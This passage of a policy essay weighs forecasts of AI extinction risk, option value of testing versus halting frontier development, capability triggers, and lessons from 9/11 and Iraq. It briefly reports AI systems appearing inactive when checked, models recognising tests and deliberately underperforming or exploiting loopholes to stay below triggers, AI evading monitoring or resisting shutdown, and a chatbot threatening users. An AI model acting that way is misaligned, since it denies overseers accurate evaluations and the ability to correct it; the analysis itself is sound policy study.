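The most thorough attempt to forecast AI extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

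| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The high estimates among the experts were at least 100 times the low estimates among the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly informal speculation about how an AI might behave. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if any estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists.

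Later results weakened the case for that preference. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

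The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, since someone can expect fast progress and little danger. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. But any superforecaster whose low estimate rested on expecting slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) dismisses combining forecasts as turning many baseless numbers into one, and Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that it helps. On the tournament's short-term questions, the group's median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which did no better than assuming that nothing would change. But participants had evidence on those questions, so combining forecasts may help much less with extinction.

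Narayanan has since joined Tetlock and others in building a panel of 339 experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The panel mostly forecasts measurable developments in AI, which his essay with Kapoor had recommended as a better use of forecasting. The panel too has underestimated the speed of progress. Its experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported.

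In spring 2026, panelists estimated the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median answers between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model.

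The panel also forecast catastrophes in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
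| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2022, because an event that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. How catastrophe is defined could also determine what regulators do. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is intolerable under many risk management frameworks and normally makes countermeasures compulsory. In the survey of 272 experts, most of the AI risks reached that level. The panel's estimates for 2030 were far below it, probably largely because the panel defined catastrophe much more strictly.

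Individual researchers have published much higher numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (Shendruk), and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without specifying a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would make no sense because they cover different periods and assume different policies. They also come from people who chose to speak out.

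The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the alarm but prefer this kind of blunt warning to a probability, because officials interpret the same number in very different ways. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times smaller.

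### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people therefore owes them a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of AI models would take something valuable from the people and companies that use open models, and the government would have to justify this by a danger that may not exist.

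Tokson objects that the principle would invalidate a large share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification when they could only roughly estimate the risks. This objection is strong against the principle as worded, but weaker against the milder demand that officials explain where a number came from, which a government could meet without quantifying the danger precisely.

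The principle is also one-sided. A person who reasonably rejects the belief that frontier AI is safe still bears the danger if the state leaves developers alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Public support cannot satisfy a principle meant to protect people who disagree with the majority, and wanting human control is different from wanting a halt. But a government that required safety testing would hardly be imposing the belief of a small group.

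### Estimating the danger step by step

Tokson also rejects the claim that past cases are useless. He divides AI extinction into steps that do have precedents, so that an analyst can estimate each one and multiply the results:

- Researchers build AI that is more capable than people. AI already outperforms people at chess, Go and many other tasks.
- Its goals conflict with human interests. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted all of it, and another learned to appear inactive when researchers were checking.
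- The less capable species dies out. Humans have driven the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

These precedents distinguish AI extinction from an alien landing, for which nobody has similar evidence, but they do not produce a precise estimate. One analyst might give the three steps probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 percent, which multiply to 10 percent. Another might choose 40, 10 and 2.5 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent. Both could cite the same precedents, yet their estimates would differ by a factor of 100.

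Progress since 2024 has made the first of these steps more likely, but it is less directly relevant to the other two. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about this risk in several ways. For the wording with a median answer of 5 percent, most respondents put the risk below 10 percent.

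### Uncertainty about restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the case for restricting AI development is unproven. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promised to defend this in a later essay. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it. The objection is sound, because a claim about how restrictions would change the risk needs past cases or a theory just as much as a claim about the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim and still oppose restrictions because of their other drawbacks.

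Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe, which a single estimate does not show. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, forecasters might give a low probability of impact because they expected people to divert it. It would be absurd to cancel the diversion because of that forecast. Some members of the 2026 panel reasoned similarly about AI, since they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. Their estimates therefore cannot show that such rules are unnecessary.

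A government also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. In the invented example, rejecting the testing law makes sense only if the probability is below the break-even point of about 1 in 17,000, and rejecting the halt makes sense only if it is below about 1.8 percent. As with Sunstein's dogs, the choice is not evidence about the danger, but ministers who reject testing should be willing to defend the claim that the probability is below about 1 in 17,000, or explain which other number in the calculation they dispute.

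Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Under that rule, a government can decide what to do when the evidence is poor, but only by favoring developers, and who bears the burden does not affect how large the danger is.

### A hundredfold disagreement in the invented example

If advisers disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 34 million people, whether the disagreement matters for policy depends on how high their estimates are.

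| Range of estimates | Testing and reporting | Halt to frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 percent | Depends on the estimate | Not worth its cost |
| 0.01 to 1 percent | Worth its cost | Not worth its cost |
| 0.1 to 10 percent | Worth its cost | Depends on the estimate |

If the estimates run from 0.01 to 1 percent, the government can decide on both the testing and the halt without settling the dispute. If they run from 0.1 to 10 percent, it can still order testing, which has an expected benefit of 34 billion dollars even at the lower end. But the halt has an expected loss of about 2.8 trillion dollars at the lower end and an expected gain of 14 trillion at the upper end, so ministers would have to base that decision entirely on a number that nobody can check, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to that.

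The result changes if the catastrophe is extinction. The halt would then be worth its cost at any probability above about 1 in 14,000, provided it still cut the risk in half and created no new dangers. Both medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for experts, are far above that level, so either would justify the halt. The important questions would be whether anyone has good grounds for thinking the risk is as high as 1 in 14,000, and how much a halt would reduce it.

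Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Testing meets the first condition. It meets the second only if its other benefits are worth more than the 2 billion dollars it would cost the government. Those benefits might be large enough. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so testing would roughly pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of one year's losses.

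The reader who raised the point about uncertainty also asked whether policies should do well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule does not ensure that they do. At a probability of 10 percent, testing leaves a 9 percent chance of catastrophe, and a government that chose testing over the halt would give up more than 10 trillion dollars in expected benefits. Their rule is a good way to find measures that a divided government can adopt now, but the government cannot use it to tell whether those measures are enough.

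### What would make the forecasts usable

Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in theory overcome it. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. In their view, existing forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence, and reasonable opinions about the probabilities still vary widely.

Forecasts of smaller harms would help because people can check them. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Assuming such an event happened by 2050, both groups gave about a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. A forecaster who did well on many such questions would have a relevant record, though not a record on extinction.

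Such questions are most useful when people who disagree about extinction also answer them differently, but questions like that are hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked together for developments that would bring their estimates closer, but expected even the best near-term evidence to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

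A government considering a halt would also need separate forecasts of the danger with and without it, covering the same period and using the same definition of catastrophe. If the two groups disagreed about the overall danger but agreed that the halt would reduce it very little, ministers could reject the halt without deciding which group was right.

Judging by the asteroid estimates, a theory of AI extinction risk would require researchers to measure how often AI systems evade monitoring or resist shutdown, and to establish how the frequency and severity of such incidents change as the systems become more capable. They could then extrapolate from small failures to large ones, though less reliably than for asteroids, because a more capable system might hide its failures and developers change their safeguards after each incident.

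## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Research of that kind could take years, and companies will keep building more capable systems in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for better evidence is therefore reasonable only if a government can safely wait for it. That depends on what the government would learn by waiting and whether it could still act on what it learned.

### A choice in two periods

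Option value is what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Suppose the government in the invented example thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the danger is real. The catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent if the danger is real and zero otherwise, so the overall probability is 1 percent. Halting frontier development again has a net gain of 14 trillion dollars if the danger is real, but the government loses the halt's cost of 3 trillion dollars if it is not.

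We now divide the decision into two periods. In the first, the government can require testing and reporting at a cost of 2 billion dollars. By the second, the tests have shown whether the danger is real, and officials have learned from the reports who is building frontier models, which they must know to enforce a halt. To isolate the option value, we assume that testing does nothing else to reduce the danger and that no catastrophe happens in the first period.

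| Policy | If the danger is real | If it is not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt now | Gain of 14 trillion dollars | Loss of 3 trillion dollars | Loss of 1.3 trillion dollars |
| Test now, halt later only if the danger is real | Gain of 14 trillion dollars | Loss of 2 billion dollars | Gain of 1.4 trillion dollars |

A government that had to decide once and for all would not halt. But testing is worth about 700 times its cost, because it lets the government halt only if halting is worthwhile. American health officials faced a similar choice in 1976, when they could have stockpiled a swine flu vaccine and watched for the disease instead of vaccinating at once.

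The answer changes if the danger is more likely and the warning less reliable. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real. On average, halting now then gains 5.5 trillion dollars, while testing first gains 7 trillion if the warning always comes in time, and proportionally less if it sometimes comes too late for a halt to help. The government does better to halt at once if the warning comes in time in fewer than about 79 percent of cases.

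Waiting is better when a government can detect harm quickly and undo it. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, officials can watch for complaints, order a correction and make the company pay. But if the harm is permanent or its signs appear late, as they did with asbestos, it is better to act before the evidence arrives.

Learning must also be fast relative to changes in the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma that arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. They found that in about a year, the software tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. By spring 2026, METR had measured this length at just over three hours.

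Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early only adds up. If a failure spreading between connected systems doubles its damage every week, waiting four weeks makes the damage 16 times as large, but four weeks of extra safeguards cost only four times as much as one. This is a good argument for acting early against failures that spread through connected infrastructure, but it applies less well to a catastrophe that happens all at once. The losses from a long halt in AI development may also multiply, because each year's lost progress would have helped with the next.

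### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

The economics of such choices goes back to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on whether to develop wilderness. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the land and keeping the option to develop it later has extra value while people are still learning what the land is worth. Christian Gollier and colleagues extended the argument in 2000 to harmful substances that accumulate. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify tighter early limits, but only under certain assumptions, such as that people's prudence (their tendency to save more when the future is less certain) is at least twice their aversion to risk.

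Sunstein gave the idea a legal form in 2006 with his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators facing an irreversible loss of uncertain likelihood or timing should be willing to pay up to the option value to keep their options open. American law already contains a modest version. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must report any irreversible commitment of federal resources before they go ahead with a major project, though they may still make the commitment.

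Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, as Sunstein recognized, because every death and every dollar spent is irreversible in some sense. A government needs to know which options it would lose by waiting. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists them for AI by asking what could stop governments from restraining AI development later, even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but his question also matters to a government that thinks a halt is unjustified today.

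Barnett assumes that governments would restrain AI by monitoring the large clusters of chips that companies use to train frontier models. He rates some obstacles as reversible, such as company lobbying or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Others would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that no government tracks. The worst are almost impossible to reverse:

- **Better algorithms.** Estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls range from 3 to 60 times a year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years.
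- **A dangerous model that already exists.** A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett thinks nobody may be able to tell when governments pass the point of no return, so he recommends taking inexpensive steps soon. The best candidate is tracking new chips, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and chips are much harder to find after they are sold. The rest of his plan is expensive, since it includes moving existing clusters into monitored data centers and restricting research. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so under that broad definition governments may have lost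 some of their ability to turn back before acting to preserve it.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Suppose the government could halt development at once and, if the danger turned out not to be real, lift the halt after the first period at a total cost of half a trillion dollars. At the original odds of 1 in 10, this policy gains about 0.95 trillion dollars on average, whereas an irreversible halt loses 1.3 trillion. A government that wants to act early should therefore consider carefully how it would lift the rule. Having the rule expire unless legislators renew it would help, but it would not bring back researchers who had moved abroad or erase a lead that a rival had gained. A halt would also slow learning, because researchers could not test models that had not been built.

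Some legal forms are much easier for governments to change than others. Kolt and colleagues note that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted only until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend, though it includes procedures for changing some key provisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) advises governments not to pass laws that depend on monitoring technology that does not yet exist, because nobody could enforce them. Governments should first fund research on that technology, and meanwhile agree on standards for registering chips and for checking the identity of customers who rent computing power.

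### How a demand for evidence can block it

Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives, and AI companies control much of it. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this case to argue that a government that demands too much evidence before it regulates can make evidence harder to get.

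Legal liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, the email may later help someone sue the company. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about this. A company that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. If the government also refuses to regulate until someone proves the danger, the company has a second reason not to look.

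Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. In the invented example, their reasoning would strongly support testing now and give much weaker support to the halt.

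They propose 15 measures, none of which assumes that a particular danger is real:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register frontier models, even ones they did not plan to release, and document their intended uses, computing resources, security and shutdown procedures.
- Developers would assess the risks themselves, have an independent party do the same, and report on how they planned to reduce them.
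- After release, developers would monitor how people used their models and report serious incidents.
- The public would get edited versions of these documents and regulators the full ones, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and require labels on AI-generated content.

By their count, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted only one, an AI institute.

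Some developers will object that reporting rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that heavier rules were needed, which is a proper use of evidence. That is a good answer as long as the rules only require reporting. A rule that bars developers from releasing a model until an outside assessor approves it is substantive, and the government needs a better reason for it.

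Comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry, which for years demanded more proof that smoking was harmful, is a less convincing argument for acting now. The comparison gives a reason to distrust companies that call for more research. But smokers were already dying in the 1960s, and researchers could count the deaths. Nobody has such a count for loss of control over AI, so proof may be missing because the danger isn't there or because companies haven't disclosed it.

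Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which held that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They found its recommendations too vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group, which included Narayanan, published a more specific proposal in *Science*. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence.

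Many of their recommendations overlap with the 15 measures, including testing before release, monitoring after release and more disclosure. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out how easily someone could misuse it. Doing so breaks most developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about how to judge a danger. Bommasani and his co-authors would concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For biological weapons, officials can compare what a novice achieves using a chatbot with what a novice achieves using a search engine. Loss of control has no such baseline, because no earlier technology could escape its operators in this way. However, neither side's evidence is a reason against requiring testing now.

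### Rules with triggers

People who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment binds a developer or government to take a stated measure if an AI model gains a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model's weights against theft and restrict access to the model if it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A skeptic who expects no such model gives up nothing by agreeing. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend this approach and note that governments already use it in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

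Companies have adopted triggers more widely than governments have. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. Most such commitments were voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices law.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying security measures mainly to demonstrated capabilities, because a government that waits until a model is in wide use may act too late. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models may call for different treatment. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download a similar one, but it could prevent a great deal of harm if they cannot and defenders need six months to repair their systems.

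Triggers can also depend on the costs of error. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the expected cost of a false alarm with that of a miss. If the ratio of the first to the second is very low, the government imposes the measure at once (a red light). If it is very high, the government lets the technology proceed (green). In between, the government waits and monitors (amber).

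For the halt in the two-period example, the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.9 × 3 trillion dollars, or 2.7 trillion, and the expected cost of a miss is 0.1 × 14 trillion, or 1.4 trillion. The ratio is about 1.9, so the government should order the halt once it sees a test result at least 1.9 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If testing again cuts the probability by a tenth, its ratio is only about 0.005, and the government should require testing at once unless scientists can already tell well whether the danger is real.

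The width of the amber range depends on the quality of the evidence. If tests cannot distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one at all, there is no amber range, and the government should act whenever the ratio is below 1 and hold back whenever it is above 1. It would reject the halt at odds of 1 in 10, but at even odds the ratio would fall to about 0.2 and it would order the halt immediately. Under Kaivanto's model, waiting is justified only when the evidence might change the decision, although people often give weak evidence as a reason to wait.

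Kaivanto uses the model to justify regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and scale in which a company tests a product while the regulator watches. These limits keep the harm from a miss small enough for an amber light. He concedes that this works for a particular application, such as a medical device, but not for a general-purpose AI model, which has too many possible uses for anyone to list the losses from error. Opposing groups would also dispute those losses. His rule is therefore more useful for identifying which number ministers disagree about than for making the decision automatically.

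### How triggers can fail

At present, the developer usually measures whether its own model has reached the trigger. It has a commercial reason to find that the model has not. The *Science* article cites press reports that companies under pressure to release models had cut internal testing time. Outside testers can help, but they may depend on the developer for payment and access. Bommasani and his co-authors want developers and testers to disclose who paid for the tests, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.

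A government can avoid relying on capability tests by using computing power as the trigger for action. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Officials can know before training starts how much computing power a company plans to use. But the measure is crude, and it becomes cruder as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues also report that gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for registration, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company. A threshold that triggered a halt would need to be much more accurate.

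A model might also hide a dangerous capability by performing worse whenever it recognizes a test, which could keep its results below the trigger. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. One remedy is to apply the safeguards unless tests rule the capability out, as several developers did for biological weapons in 2025. That protects the public when the tests are inconclusive, but not when a model fails on purpose, because the tests then seem to rule out an ability that the model has. Testers would need other evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal workings or records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

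Even an accurate trigger is useless if the response comes too late. A legislature that waits for the warning before debating a halt may need a year or more, during which capabilities can grow severalfold. It can save time by passing the law in advance and letting an official order the measure once the trigger is met. Kolt and colleagues favor open-ended standards over very detailed triggers, since nobody can foresee every danger, and they would let regulators act on interim test results. But under open-ended standards, companies cannot predict what will bring on a restriction, and an official with wide discretion may choose to do nothing. A precise trigger is harder to ignore, but legislators can still repeal it. They would face the most pressure to do so when a model became capable enough to meet it, because such a model would also be very valuable.

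These weaknesses compound. If tests catch a dangerous capability 90 percent of the time, and the government then acts in time in 80 percent of those cases, waiting works only 72 percent of the time. That is below the 79 percent needed for waiting to beat an immediate halt when the danger has an even chance of being real. If the danger had a 1 in 10 chance of being real, waiting would still gain about 1 trillion dollars on average, while an immediate halt would still lose money.

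### How much warning to expect

Whether a government can safely wait for evidence depends mainly on whether the first clear signs would appear early enough for it to respond before serious harm occurs. If tests reveal a dangerous capability two years before anyone can do great damage with it, and officials can enforce a halt within one year, they can wait. If they would have only three months' warning, they need to prepare the halt in advance or begin it before the signs appear.

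The record so far is somewhat encouraging, because the rogue AI swarms of 2026 were discovered before they caused a catastrophe. But people can learn only from the failures they notice, and noticing a series of small incidents would not show that they would also notice a large one.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by recording when a capability first appears in a laboratory, when testers detect it, when outsiders obtain it and when someone first uses it to do harm. They could also plant a known dangerous ability in a model, train the model to hide it, and measure how often independent testers find it. Governments could hold drills to time their response, from the first report until the last large cluster stops training. Most of this depends on companies reporting incidents and giving testers access, so a government that waits without requiring either will not learn how long it can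 safely wait.

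## What the counterterrorism record shows

American counterterrorism policy includes examples of both underreaction and overreaction. The government failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, despite months of warnings, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. It also spent far more on domestic security after 2001, and researchers have estimated the benefits of that spending. These cases are a good test of whether officials who act on low-probability threats go on to overreact.

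### The warnings before September 11

In the spring and summer of 2001, US intelligence agencies received an unprecedented number of reports that al-Qaeda was planning something large. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the president's daily intelligence briefing carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. On June 28, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote to Condoleezza Rice that signs of a coming attack "had reached a crescendo". The August 6 briefing included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned activity consistent with preparations for hijackings.

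Officials responded vigorously abroad. They put US troops in six countries on the highest alert, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, closed the embassy in Yemen and worked with some 20 countries to break up suspected cells. They did very little at home, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to be alert but required no new security on planes. Most of the warnings pointed overseas, and few gave a time, place, method or target. Domestic agencies also had no plan for such a threat, and nobody told them to make one.

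A few leads were more specific. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whose companions it had been tracking in Southeast Asia, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for him to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. On August 28 an FBI analyst sent the New York office a request to find his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar, but marked it routine, which gave agents 30 days. Both men took part in the attacks two weeks later.

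*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, sorts the failures into imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Some officials had imagined such an attack. In 1999, FAA analysts considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely because the hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners dropped an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because they thought it too unrealistic. Before 9/11, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Even Clarke, in a note to Rice a week before the attacks, described a possible toll of hundreds, not thousands.

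After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would give each plan away, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defenses against the worst possibilities. The 9/11 Commission thought that analysts using this method would soon have realized that al-Qaeda needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, which would have made flight training a sign to watch for. In August 2001, Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested after behaving suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings they issued. The Commission concluded that nobody had really tried the method against al-Qaeda, so the method itself had not failed.

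A one percent rule probably would not have done better. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of threat reports, and no government could treat them all as certain. He also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the administration had adopted it immediately.

Leaving known weaknesses in place, rather than failing to stop this particular plot, was therefore the clear proof of neglect. The commissioners list changes that any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have suggested, including hardened cockpit doors, wider no-fly lists and new instructions for crews, who had learned to cooperate with hijackers. None of these required knowing the date or the target. But the commissioners also observe, "It is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem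 still seems minor."

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could build a weapon by the end of the decade. They also believed it had biological weapons, mobile factories to make more, and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile factories, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an inquiry that President Bush set up, concluded that the main prewar assessments "were all wrong."

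The false alarm led to heavy losses of life and money. *Blood and Treasure*, a Brown University paper on the years 2003 to 2023, estimates that between 550,000 and 580,000 people have been killed in Iraq and Syria since the invasion, and that several times as many may have died from indirect causes such as preventable disease. The United States had spent about $1.79 trillion, a total that will reach $2.89 trillion with veterans' care through 2050. These figures include the later fighting in Syria, so only part of them may be due to the 2003 decision. Brown's Costs of War project puts the cost of all the wars that followed September 11 at about $8 trillion.

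Those totals do not show what a careful official should have concluded in 2002. The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept some weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors, and other countries' intelligence services shared the suspicion. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq a decade earlier. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a program far more advanced than they had believed. That mistake influenced their judgments for years.

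But the commissioners found that the evidence had serious weaknesses which the agencies could have recognized at the time:

- **The aluminum tubes.** Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.
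- **The mobile factories.** Nearly all the information came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell.

Analysts had begun to demand evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment. The agencies admitted in their October 2002 estimate, quoted in The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the Iraqi programs. But they still gave policymakers too little idea of how thin the evidence was.

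The invasion of Iraq was an overreaction even if one accepts much of what the intelligence agencies believed. They thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009, so inspectors, who had returned in 2002, had several years to learn more. The chemical and biological claims seemed more urgent because those weapons supposedly existed already, but inspectors could investigate them too. Suppose the government feared a nuclear attack that would kill 500,000 people, a loss of $5 trillion at $10 million per life. A war costing $2.89 trillion would break even only if it lowered the chance of that attack by about 58 percentage points, before counting anyone killed in the war. Officials who expected the war to cost a tenth as much would have needed a reduction of only about 6 points, so their forecast of the cost mattered as much as their estimate of the threat.

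It is much harder to show that Cheney's rule caused the war. Suskind claims that the rule guided the administration for years, but the agencies told the president that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones, not that there was a one percent chance of this. Anyone who believed them did not need a rule for small chances. The rule also can't explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not Pakistan, whose retired nuclear scientists had actually met bin Laden.

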